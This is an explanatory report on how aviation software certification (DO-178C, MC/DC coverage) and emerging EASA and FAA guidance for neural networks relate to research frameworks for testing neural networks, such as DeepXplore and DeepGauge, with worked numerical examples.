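# How well neural network testing frameworks meet aviation assurance needs

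## What aviation certification asks of software tests

An aviation authority must approve an aircraft and its software before the aircraft can enter service. Authorities look for assurance, meaning planned work and recorded evidence that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its use. Tests supply much of that evidence. Engineers now want aircraft to use neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples, for tasks such as avoiding other traffic or interpreting camera images. Since 2017 researchers have built many frameworks that test such networks and score the tests by some measure of coverage, which is the share of a list of targets that the tests reached. Whether those scores can count towards an approval depends on what authorities expect tests to show, and that expectation has changed little for conventional software since the early 1990s.

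Alp, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, lists four purposes of testing in aviation: helping engineers develop a design, verifying that the design works and is robust, showing an authority that it complies with the rules, and checking that each finished product matches the design. Analysis and inspection can also demonstrate compliance, but testing remains central. Most of what follows concerns tests that an applicant presents to an authority, which must meet a stricter standard than tests that only help a developer find bugs.

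### DO-178C and its five levels

The guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. The American standards body RTCA published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the equivalent ED-12C a month later. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* describes the previous edition, DO-178B, as the primary route to approval for about two decades. DO-178C kept the same stated purpose.

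US and European aviation authorities recognise DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, a method they accept for showing that a product meets a rule, but it is not law. Its standing comes from documents such as *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), the matching text from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). An applicant may propose another method, but EASA must approve it and expects an equivalent level of software safety. An applicant who chooses DO-178C must meet every objective for the software's level and produce records of the work.

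Authorities certify aircraft software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, as *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains. A safety assessment of the whole system therefore comes first. Engineers work out how the failure of a given function would affect the aircraft, and the severity of that effect determines the software's design assurance level (DAL). Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Visure Solutions, a software vendor, classifies failures at the levels in between as hazardous (B), major (C) and minor (D).

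The level sets how thorough the tests must be. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) lists the test objectives for each level. The tutorial covers DO-178B, but the FAA treats that edition's levels as consistent with those in DO-178C.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements that tests must cover | Structural coverage demanded |
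|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | High-level and low-level | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | High-level and low-level | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | High-level and low-level | Statement |
| D | Minor | High-level | None |
| E | No safety effect | None | None |

High-level requirements state what the software must do. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them.

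### From requirement to test

A drone project shows how the chain of evidence begins. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) presents a worked example at level B, in which the team built software that detects other aircraft and steers a drone away from them. Under one system requirement, the software must detect cooperative traffic (aircraft that transmit their own position) at a range of at least 20 nautical miles. That requirement became high-level requirement HLR_002, which became low-level requirement LLR-0010. The team then linked the functions in the source code to the low-level requirements, so that a reviewer could trace a line of code back to the requirement behind it.

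Links between requirements, code and tests run in both directions because each direction catches a different failure. Tracing forwards from the requirements reveals unfinished work, where a requirement has no code or no test. Tracing backwards reveals code with no requirement above it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) stresses that such code counts as a finding against the applicant even if it works correctly.

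Requirements can also be wrong. Zrelli and colleagues modelled theirs in Alloy, a tool that searches a logical model for counterexamples, and found a case in which the system identified a collision threat but did not respond with a manoeuvre. The cause was vague wording in two high-level requirements about when a manoeuvre should start and which threat takes priority, and a test based on that wording might well have passed. The team rewrote both requirements and added two more.

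Engineers next write requirements-based tests for each requirement, using both normal and abnormal inputs and taking the expected results from the requirement. A first analysis then confirms that every requirement has tests. Hayhurst and colleagues give three reasons why this is not enough: the requirements may not describe everything the code does, they may be too coarse for their tests to exercise every behaviour, and tests written from requirements cannot rule out functions that nobody asked for.

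An example is a requirement to monitor a stop light. One programmer writes code that reports red when the red lamp is lit, while another's code reports red when neither green nor yellow is lit. The two programs agree when the light works normally, but if all three lamps fail, the second still reports red. A tester who works only from the requirement cannot tell which version was written, so someone has to look at the code.

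### Structural coverage, and MC/DC on a small decision

Structural coverage is the share of a program's structure that the requirements-based tests exercised. A line of code counts as exercised only if it ran and someone compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the official clarification of the purposes of structural coverage, which are to provide evidence that engineers verified the code structure to the degree required for its software level, to help demonstrate that there are no unintended functions, and to establish how thorough the requirements-based tests were.

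To illustrate the three grades of coverage, suppose a program raises an alarm if (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are each true or false. DO-178C calls each letter a condition and the whole expression a decision.

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. One test with A and B true and C false (TTF) is enough, because it sets off the alarm and runs the alarm's code. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the same test would still pass.

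Decision coverage requires the decision to come out both true and false, which TTF and FTF achieve. But a program that omitted B and C and raised the alarm whenever A was true would pass both tests.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes much of this gap. Every condition and every decision must take both values, every entry and exit point must be used, and tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome independently. The usual way to show it is to change one condition while holding the others still. Four tests suffice here:

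| Test | A | B | C | (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | True |
| FTF | False | True | False | False |
| TFF | True | False | False | False |
| TFT | True | False | True | True |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so that pair isolates A. In the same way, TTF and TFF isolate B, and TFF and TFT isolate C. The program that is missing B and C now fails because it raises the alarm on TFF.

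MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, and testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. The difference is small for three conditions, where MC/DC needs at least four tests instead of eight, but Hayhurst and colleagues report airborne code with more than 36 conditions in a single expression. At 100 tests a second, running every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests. NASA's software handbook recommends MC/DC where running the full set is impractical.

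### What a gap reveals, and what full coverage leaves open

When the tests leave some code unexercised, the guidance lists four possible causes, each with its own remedy. If a test is missing for an existing requirement, engineers add the test. If a programmer added sensible behaviour that nobody wrote down, they add a requirement and a test for it. If the code is dead, meaning it was left behind by mistake, they delete it. If the code is deactivated, meaning the developers kept it on purpose but do not intend to run it in this configuration, they provide evidence that it cannot run by accident.

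Any test added to cover an untested line of code must start from a requirement. An engineer may not simply read the line, devise an input that makes it run, and record the output as correct. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that tests written from the code use the code as the standard of correctness, so they cannot reveal that it omits a requirement, and they may miss simple coding errors.

A coverage gap can also reveal an error that the tests missed. In one of Hayhurst and colleagues' exercises, the requirement is A and (B xor C), where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true, but the programmer mistakenly writes B and (B xor C). Four requirements-based tests all give the expected answers. However, coverage analysis shows that the "xor" part is largely untested, because two of the tests set B to false, which makes the result false whatever the value of the "xor" part. The engineer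 who returns to the requirement to write the missing test finds that the code has B where it should have A.

Full coverage measures the tests and does not prove the code correct. If the alarm's programmer had mistakenly written (A and B) xor C, all four tests would still give the right answers and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty program. Only TTT, which is not among the four, would reveal the error. Full coverage can also miss a wrong numerical threshold. For a function that should switch on above an altitude of 2,500, tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, but the actual switching point could lie almost anywhere between them. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501, which they choose based on the requirement, not the coverage criterion. Coverage also doesn't reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, because missing code cannot show up as unexecuted.

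The drone project had an ordinary coverage gap. Zrelli and colleagues ran their software on simulated aircraft positions and sensor detections while a commercial tool recorded which code executed. In one file, `maneuver_determination.c`, the runs covered 62% of statements and 39% of branches and decisions. Level B requires full coverage of both, or a justification for whatever is left. The team traced the shortfall to support functions that Simulink, a modelling tool, had generated automatically. For example, the simulated inputs never exercised `rtIsNaNF`, which checks whether a value is "not a number", the marker computers use for an invalid result.

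Under DO-178C, the next question is which requirement calls for that check. If a requirement on the integrity of sensor data covers it, the project lacks a test with invalid data. If no requirement covers it, the project needs to add one, or remove or justify the code. Zrelli and colleagues expected more specialised test cases to raise the figures. They also ran 44 test cases drawn from the requirements, and all passed, but they published no final coverage figure and had not completed the integration phase. The 62% and 39% came from the simulated scenarios, so they indicate progress but do not measure coverage by requirements-based tests, which DO-178C requires. They were still useful for diagnosis because they led to a specific function and a question about it that an engineer could answer.

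### Checking the tools and the people

Tools that measure test coverage can make mistakes. A typical tool inserts probes into the program, runs the tests and records which probes execute. The probes change the program, so engineers usually run the same tests on the original version and compare the results. Hayhurst and colleagues also warn of failures that are harder to notice. Some tools can handle only a limited number of conditions in one expression and may ignore a larger expression completely.

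Under DO-178C, applicants qualify a tool to show that they can rely on it when its output replaces or reduces other checks. A companion document, DO-330, contains the qualification objectives. The five tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5, and the choice depends on how engineers use the tool and how its errors could affect the process. The FAA's table for carrying over older qualifications assigns TQL-1 to development tools for level A software and TQL-4 or TQL-5 to verification tools. Qualification is therefore stricter for a tool that can introduce an error into the flying software than for one that can only fail to detect an error.

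Someone other than the person who produced the evidence must review it, and higher assurance levels require more independence. In the drone project, a reviewer who had not drafted the high-level requirements checked them using a checklist. When the reviewer found a problem, the original author logged it as a defect and the team revised the requirements. A later review of the architecture showed that some components lacked inputs. Independence here means a different person but not necessarily a different organisation, since the reviewer named on the checklists was a developer on the same team.

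### Where a neural network keeps its behaviour

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and one further number called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which passes positive values through unchanged and turns negative values into zero. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b:

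output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

If a neuron has weights of 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2, inputs of 3 and 1 give 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the neuron outputs 0.7. Inputs of 1 and 2 give 0.5 − 2 + 0.2 = −1.3, which is negative, so the neuron outputs zero. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a steering command or an image label. Goodloe notes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that many networks have thousands of neurons in more than a hundred layers.

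In the most common form of training, engineers give a neural network's weights starting values, show the network examples with the right answers attached, and let an optimisation algorithm repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the error, so nobody chooses the final weights by hand. Engineers hope the trained network will generalise, that is, perform well on inputs from its domain that were not in the training data. Training can then stop for good, which fixes the weights, and a fixed network computes the same output every time it receives the same input. Outputs do vary from run to run in systems that pick their answers partly at random, as language models often do. Zietsman gives this variation as one reason aviation's methods break down for AI, but a fixed network on an aircraft need not have that problem.

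The problem starts earlier, with the requirements. Goodloe calls a requirement an actionable specification when engineers can refine it until it states precisely what the software must do, and therefore what would count as misbehaviour. Collision avoidance has such specifications because engineers already know how to build it by conventional means. Image recognition does not. A developer may have gigabytes of bird photographs and still be unable to write down what makes one of the birds a cardinal. The examples replace the specification, or as Goodloe puts it, "the data is the algorithm". European regulators have responded with learning assurance, which extends assurance to the data, the training and the verification of the learned model.

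Even a good specification describes only the function as a whole. The program that runs a trained network is short and conventional. It multiplies, adds and sets negative values to zero. An engineer can trace each of these steps to a requirement, and a few tests may be enough to execute every statement. But the network's behavior depends on its weights, which no engineer wrote from a requirement. With different weights, the same program could turn the aircraft the other way, even though its requirements and structural coverage would be unchanged.

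## What regulators ask for when the software is a neural network

Aviation authorities recognise that learned weights break the usual links between requirements and code. The FAA writes in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that "those links are broken" when a system learns its behaviour, and therefore considers its existing guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate for learned systems.

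Neither the FAA nor EASA has yet issued a binding rule on the test evidence for a neural network on an aircraft. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare how the two authorities are filling the gap. They write as future applicants, since they work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. EASA drafts general guidance and then applies it to products, whereas the FAA starts with individual products and plans to generalise from them. An applicant in Europe can therefore consult a long list of objectives, but one in the United States has to agree much of the evidence with the agency case by case.

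### EASA's concept papers and proposed rule

EASA published its main guidance, Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, in March 2024. Issue 02 covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which make decisions or take actions under a person's oversight. It does not cover Level 3 systems, which operate with little or no human intervention. These levels describe how much authority a system has and are separate from design assurance levels A to E.

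Issue 02 is not law, and EASA cautions that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance" and does not guarantee approval. It still matters because EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how one project will handle an unusual issue. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already done so for early applications from several manufacturers and suppliers. At first, EASA will accept only applications whose machine learning components contain no items at level A or B and whose developers train the model on labelled examples before it enters service.

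Many of the objectives come with "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's early suggestions for meeting them. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA does not specify which tools and processes to use, so developers have to work out their own.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August, but has not yet finalised it. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic).

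Formal rulemaking has moved more slowly. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote them in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They form a general framework for Level 1 and Level 2 systems, which a second proposal will apply to the rules for each area of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date for the second proposal. On 10 September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described it as still to come. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses.

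### Two rounds of verification: the W-shaped process

EASA's guidance centres on learning assurance, which means planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise, and be robust.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the system's requirements to the code, then up the right side, testing each level against the requirements opposite it. A 2020 study by EASA and Daedalean, a developer of camera-based systems for aircraft, adapted the V into a W. Their *CoDANN II* (2021) lists the steps of the W.

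The first descent begins with the requirements for the machine learning component. Engineers then collect and prepare data, plan the learning process and train the model. On the first ascent, they verify the trained model. In the second descent, they implement it in the software and hardware that will fly, which produces what EASA calls the inference model. They then verify and integrate the inference model, independently check the data and learning, and test the result against the requirements for the component and the system.

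Engineers verify the model after training and again after implementation, and EASA expects them to use the test data set both times. That set has to stay separate from the training data, which developers use to adjust the weights, and from the validation data, which they also use during training. EASA expects strict independence for highly critical components but may tolerate some overlap between the sets for less critical ones.

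The requirements at the top of the W cover the usual matters, such as safety, function and interfaces, but they also have to define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the component is designed to work. For a network that locates a runway in camera images, the ODD might include distance, altitude, time of day and weather, and image properties such as brightness and blur from vibration. The applicant should trace these parameters to the operating conditions of the wider system, and experts should review their ranges and how they depend on one another. An engineer can then trace a test image to a set of conditions, and those conditions to a requirement, even though nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement.

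### Complete data and representative data

EASA asks applicants to check that their data sets are complete and representative. A data set is complete if it covers all parts of the ODD. One method EASA suggests for checking this is to divide the range of each operating parameter into intervals, so that the ODD becomes a grid of boxes, and then count the data points in each box. If a box is empty, the developer has no data for those conditions.

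The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of parameters. With ten intervals per parameter, four parameters give 10,000 boxes and eight give 100 million. Wider intervals reduce the number but can hide differences within a box, much as tests at 25 and 32,000 can miss an error in a threshold at 2,500. Under EASA's guidance, the width depends on the precision each parameter requires. EASA also accepts that assessing completeness will usually take several methods and considerable expert judgement.

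Representativeness concerns how often conditions occur in the data. EASA describes it as a check that the data were sampled independently from the input space according to the right distribution. For simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness, applicants can use standard statistical tests to compare the data's distribution with the expected one. Images are harder to check because, as EASA notes, nobody can list every possible background.

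A data set can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose one landing in a thousand takes place in fog at dusk. A representative set of 2,000 landings would contain about two such cases, probably too few to judge how the network performs in them. A set with equal numbers in every box would contain enough, but its average error would not predict the average error in service. An applicant may therefore need to use separate test sets or weight the results. Developers can fill gaps with synthetic data or altered copies of existing images, such as rotated or cropped ones, but EASA expects this data to meet the same quality requirements.

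### Performance on inputs that nobody tested

EASA treats completeness and representativeness as prerequisites for a generalisation bound, an upper limit on how much worse a model is likely to perform on new inputs than on the data its developers have. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise objective LM-04 as requiring quantifiable bounds, typically obtained by combining theoretical analysis with extensive tests on varied and difficult data.

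A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how a simple bound works. Take a fixed network and n test inputs, drawn independently from the distribution it will meet in service. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If the network gets 200 of 10,000 test inputs wrong, its observed error rate is 2%. At 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the added margin is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most about 3.5%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 2.3 million tests. Formulas that give tighter bounds for rare errors also depend on independent sampling from the right distribution.

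That assumption matters for any framework that selects tests to raise a coverage score. These tests are not a random sample of operating conditions, so an engineer cannot put their failure rate into the formula. They may still find faults that a random sample misses, but an applicant would need to keep their results separate from those of the random sample.

Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize objectives LM-02 and LM-05 as requiring applicants to choose suitable performance measures and check the model against them on independent data that reflect operating conditions. Robustness evidence should cover small disturbances and noise in the input as well as adverse or abnormal situations.

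The evidence must also hold for the version of the network that runs on the aircraft. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on an aircraft computer with less memory and processing power. The converted version may store numbers with fewer digits. If it rounds to two decimal places, a neuron whose sum is 0.004 outputs zero instead. One such change hardly matters, but thousands could alter the final answer. Objective LM-06 requires the applicant to document each transformation and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. The applicant therefore has to confirm on the aircraft version any test result or coverage score obtained from the training version.

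### The FAA's roadmap and six characteristics

The FAA released its roadmap at a meeting of experts on 24 July 2024, The Air Current reported. The roadmap sets out principles and plans but creates no new requirements. The FAA gives priority to "learned AI", which stays fixed in service, over "learning AI", which continues to change. It expects the existing regulations to be adequate for fixed systems, since they already require equipment to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards. However, the FAA lacks an accepted method for showing that a neural network complies with them.

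For now, the FAA works through issue papers, each of which records the criteria for a single project. It has agreed one with Collins Aerospace for a neural network that recommends cruising levels to pilots. The roadmap scheduled two draft policy documents by the end of 2024 and at least one paper on specific uses of AI in early 2026, but gave no date for an advisory circular. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, though it would not include policy the agency had already finalised.

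The FAA's roadmap gives testing the most prominence in its discussion of failures. Engineers normally list the ways each component can fail and work out the effects, but they may be unable to identify a learned system's abnormal behaviour in advance. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the component, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft to analyse failures. It says the largest challenge is assuring innocuity, which broadly means that anything a product does beyond its intended behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety. The agency also planned research into the kinds of unexpected behaviour that learned systems show, so that designers can allow for them.

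In meetings with industry, the FAA has been more specific. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency uses six characteristics to describe whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. The right-hand column of the table below applies each one to a network that estimates the distance to a runway.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | How far are the estimates from the measured distances? |
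| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside and outside its ODD | What does it output in fog that the ODD excludes? |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in prediction | How large an error is likely on a new approach? |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | How sure can engineers be of the estimate? |
| Sensitivity | How far the output changes when the input changes slightly | How much does the estimate move if the image darkens? |
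| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the domain of valid inputs | Do the data include every permitted kind of light and weather? |

The FAA expects applicants to use these characteristics to write requirements for their own system, then show how the deployed system meets them. This restores part of the link between requirements and tests, because an engineer can set a limit on expected error or sensitivity in advance and test whether the system stays within it.

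Under the second characteristic, unintended behaviour is the model's output for inputs outside its ODD. This differs from ordinary software practice under DO-178C, where behaviour is unintended if no requirement specifies it, wherever it occurs. A runway network that works in clear weather but fails whenever a particular car park is in view has a fault inside its ODD. In the FAA's scheme, that fault counts against the model's error or precision, and it could easily go unnoticed in an average over many images. A search for unintended behaviour therefore has to cover inputs inside the ODD as well as outside it.

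### The unfinished joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Industry and the authorities are also writing a common standard through a joint committee formed in 2019. EUROCAE will publish it as ED-324, and the engineering society SAE International will publish it as ARP6983. If the authorities recognise the standard as they recognised DO-178C, applicants could follow one process on both sides of the Atlantic.

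The standard is not out yet. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the target date. When the slides were written, SAE members had sent in about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft, and a second ballot was due in March 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target date of 31 December 2026.

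The first edition of the new standard will cover fixed models trained on labelled examples, for use in aircraft and air traffic management. Applicants will not be able to use it above level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. Since DO-178C requires MC/DC only at level A, researchers who design a counterpart for neural networks are targeting a level that the first edition will not cover.

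According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is instead concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. SAE International and EUROCAE defend the process as a safeguard, with stricter objectives where a failure would have more serious effects. They add that the requirements govern performance and data quality, and that the cap at level C limits the risk from a new technology.

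Regulators have good reasons to want both records of the training process and tests of the finished network. Two training runs under the same process can produce different weights if they start from different random values, so the records cannot fully describe the network that an applicant delivers. But only the records can show whether some of the test images were also in the training data, which would make the network look better than it is. Better testing frameworks would help with the FAA's concern, but they could not replace the records.

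### Whether authorities ask for coverage of neurons

Neuron coverage, the simplest way to apply structural coverage to a neural network, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. The FAA's roadmap contains no requirement for neuron coverage and no objection to it. EASA's data objectives measure completeness over operating conditions, and the learning objectives that Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise concern performance, generalisation and robustness.

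The closest thing to a rejection comes from industry, where Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that conventional structural coverage cannot distinguish a thorough set of tests from a poor one. Any input makes every neuron compute, so a single test earns a full score. This is a sound objection to counting which neurons ran, but it does not settle whether engineers can learn something from how strongly each neuron responded, which neuron coverage records.

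Both authorities allow applicants to propose methods. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal verification (mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set) and automatic generation of test data among the techniques being explored in Europe as means of compliance. The FAA has proposed that industry write a standard for validating some learned systems as "black boxes", using only their inputs and outputs. Applicants who followed such a standard might not need to measure activity inside the network. To get credit for neuron coverage, an applicant would have to explain which objective it helps to meet.

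### Seven evidence needs

No authority has published a single list of what neural network tests must provide. The seven evidence needs below are a synthesis of the documents above and serve as a common standard for judging the testing frameworks.

1. Tests traced to requirements. DO-178C requires a link between each test and a requirement. For a network, the requirement may be a limit on error within part of the ODD, which EASA asks applicants to define and trace.

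2. A justified stopping point. DO-178C uses structural coverage to judge how thorough the tests were. Issue 02 suggests counting data points across the ODD, so an applicant has to defend the choice of parameters and intervals.

3. A search for unintended behaviour. The FAA's roadmap calls for stress testing and for research into unexpected behaviour. The search should be able to find faults that average performance conceals.

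4. Data that represent the ODD. Objective DM-07 in Issue 02 asks for checks on completeness and representativeness, and data completeness is one of the FAA's six characteristics.

5. Performance and robustness with stated confidence. EASA's learning objectives call for measured performance, generalisation bounds and resilience to disturbance. The FAA's counterparts are expected error, level of confidence and sensitivity.

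6. Results that hold for the deployed model. Objective LM-06 covers the conversion from the training version to the aircraft version, and the FAA expects evidence about the system as deployed.

7. Tools that can be relied on. DO-330 sets out how to qualify software tools. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applied the same principle to AI-based tools. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should have a level of qualification that matches the risk.

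## Testing frameworks that measure activity inside the network

Most frameworks for testing neural networks address the need to justify when testing can stop. They set targets for activity inside the network, such as making every neuron respond at least once, and report the share of targets that a set of tests reached. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 studies of these methods, the earliest from 2017. Researchers use the scores to judge an existing set of tests, guide the search for new ones, and choose which tests are worth labelling with a correct answer.

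Testers need a coverage criterion, a way to generate tests, and an oracle, which is a means of deciding whether the network's answer to a test is right. Some of the frameworks below supply all three, while others supply little more than a coverage formula.

A small network makes the formulas easier to compare. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and three neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

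h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Neuron h₁ responds when the first input is larger, h₂ when the second is larger, and h₃ when the two add up to more than 1. In the formulas below, N is the set of neurons, T is the set of tests, φ(x, n) is the output of neuron n for input x, and vertical bars around a set denote its size.

### Neuron coverage and DeepXplore

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input executed all the code in most of the systems they tested but activated less than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. With a threshold t, its formula is:

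NC(T) = |{n in N : φ(x, n) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

The paper's formula has "for all x", which contradicts the definition in the text. With t = 0, three tests cover the example network completely.

| Test (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Neuron coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/3 |

The score depends on the threshold (with t = 1, the same three tests score zero), but not on what the network is for or whether its answers are right. A trained network can be just as easy to cover as this toy network. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon (2019) reached full neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with two tests.

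The DeepXplore tool takes in several trained networks that do the same job, along with unlabelled inputs on which they agree. It picks one network at random and alters an input until that network disagrees with the others. At the same time, it tries to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. One formula combines both aims:

objective(x) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂φ(x, n)

Here c is the class that the networks all predicted initially, and Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's confidence in that class. Network j is the one whose prediction should change, and n is the inactive neuron. The objective is high when the other networks still predict c, network j does not, and neuron n activates strongly. The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ to control how much each part counts.

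To raise the objective, DeepXplore computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the objective. It then moves the input a short step in the direction of steepest increase and repeats the process. The mathematics is the same as in training, except that DeepXplore adjusts the input instead of the weights.

Without limits, this search could turn a photograph into noise, so Pei and colleagues allowed only three kinds of change to images: making the whole picture lighter or darker, covering one small rectangle, or adding tiny black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. Once the networks' predictions differ, DeepXplore saves the input, updates its record of activated neurons and moves on to another starting input. It stops when it reaches the user's coverage target.

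The results are a coverage score and a set of inputs on which the networks disagree. In tests on 15 networks, Pei and colleagues found about one such input per second on a laptop. One driving network correctly steered left for a road image but steered right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy. An engineer can investigate a specific failure like this regardless of the coverage score.

Pei and colleagues also retrained networks on the generated inputs, which improved accuracy by up to 3%. An applicant who did the same could no longer count those inputs as independent test data.

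### DeepGauge's ranges and rankings

With a threshold of zero, neuron coverage treats outputs of 0.1 and 100 alike. DeepGauge, which Ma and colleagues published in 2018, makes finer distinctions. It takes in a trained network, its training data and a set of tests. It first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output. It then scores the tests by several criteria:

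- **k-multisection coverage** divides each neuron's recorded range into k equal sections. KMNC(T) = sections reached / (k × |N|).
- **Strong-activation coverage** counts U, the number of neurons that some test pushes above their recorded maximum. SNAC(T) = U / |N|.
- **Boundary coverage** also counts L, the number of neurons that some test pushes below their recorded minimum. NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 × |N|).
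- **Top-k coverage** counts the neurons that rank among the k highest outputs in their layer for at least one test. TKNC(T) = top-ranked neurons / |N|.

Suppose each neuron in the example network has a recorded range of 0 to 1, divided into four sections. The three tests produce only outputs of 0 and 1, so each neuron reaches its lowest and highest sections and misses the two in between. A fourth test, (1.5, 0), gives h₁ = 1.5, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 0.5.

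| Criterion | First three tests | After adding (1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection (k = 4) | 6/12 | 7/12 |
| Strong activation | 0/3 | 1/3 |
| Boundary | 0/6 | 1/6 |
| Top-k (k = 1) | 3/3 | 3/3 |

Three of the six boundary targets are impossible to reach because they require an output below zero, which ReLU never produces. The other three cannot be reached with valid inputs, because no neuron here can exceed 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The fourth test scored only because its input of 1.5 is outside the permitted range.

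Training data rarely drive every neuron in a real network to its true maximum, so a valid input may well push a neuron beyond its recorded range. But a tester who claims coverage from such an input still has to show that it belongs to the operational design domain (ODD).

The same criterion name can refer to different formulas. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) restates multisection coverage so that a neuron counts only when the tests reach all of its sections. Under this version, the first three tests score 0 of 3 instead of 6 of 12. The paper also simplifies boundary coverage to the upper side, which changes the 1/6 in the table to 1/3. An applicant who reports a score must therefore state the exact formula as well as the settings.

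Fine sections also create many targets. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) used the recommended 1,000 sections per neuron in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*. LeNet-5, another digit reader, is tiny by current standards, with 268 neurons by Pei and colleagues' count, but it would have 268,000 targets at this setting.

DeepGauge has no algorithm of its own for generating tests (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). Its developers used existing attack methods, which make small changes to an input to provoke a wrong answer, and showed that the altered inputs raised coverage.

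### DeepCover's version of MC/DC

All the criteria so far score neurons one at a time, whereas MC/DC concerns how one condition affects a decision. Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC to neural networks in a set of criteria known as DeepCover. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. They also allow groups of neurons to take the place of single ones.

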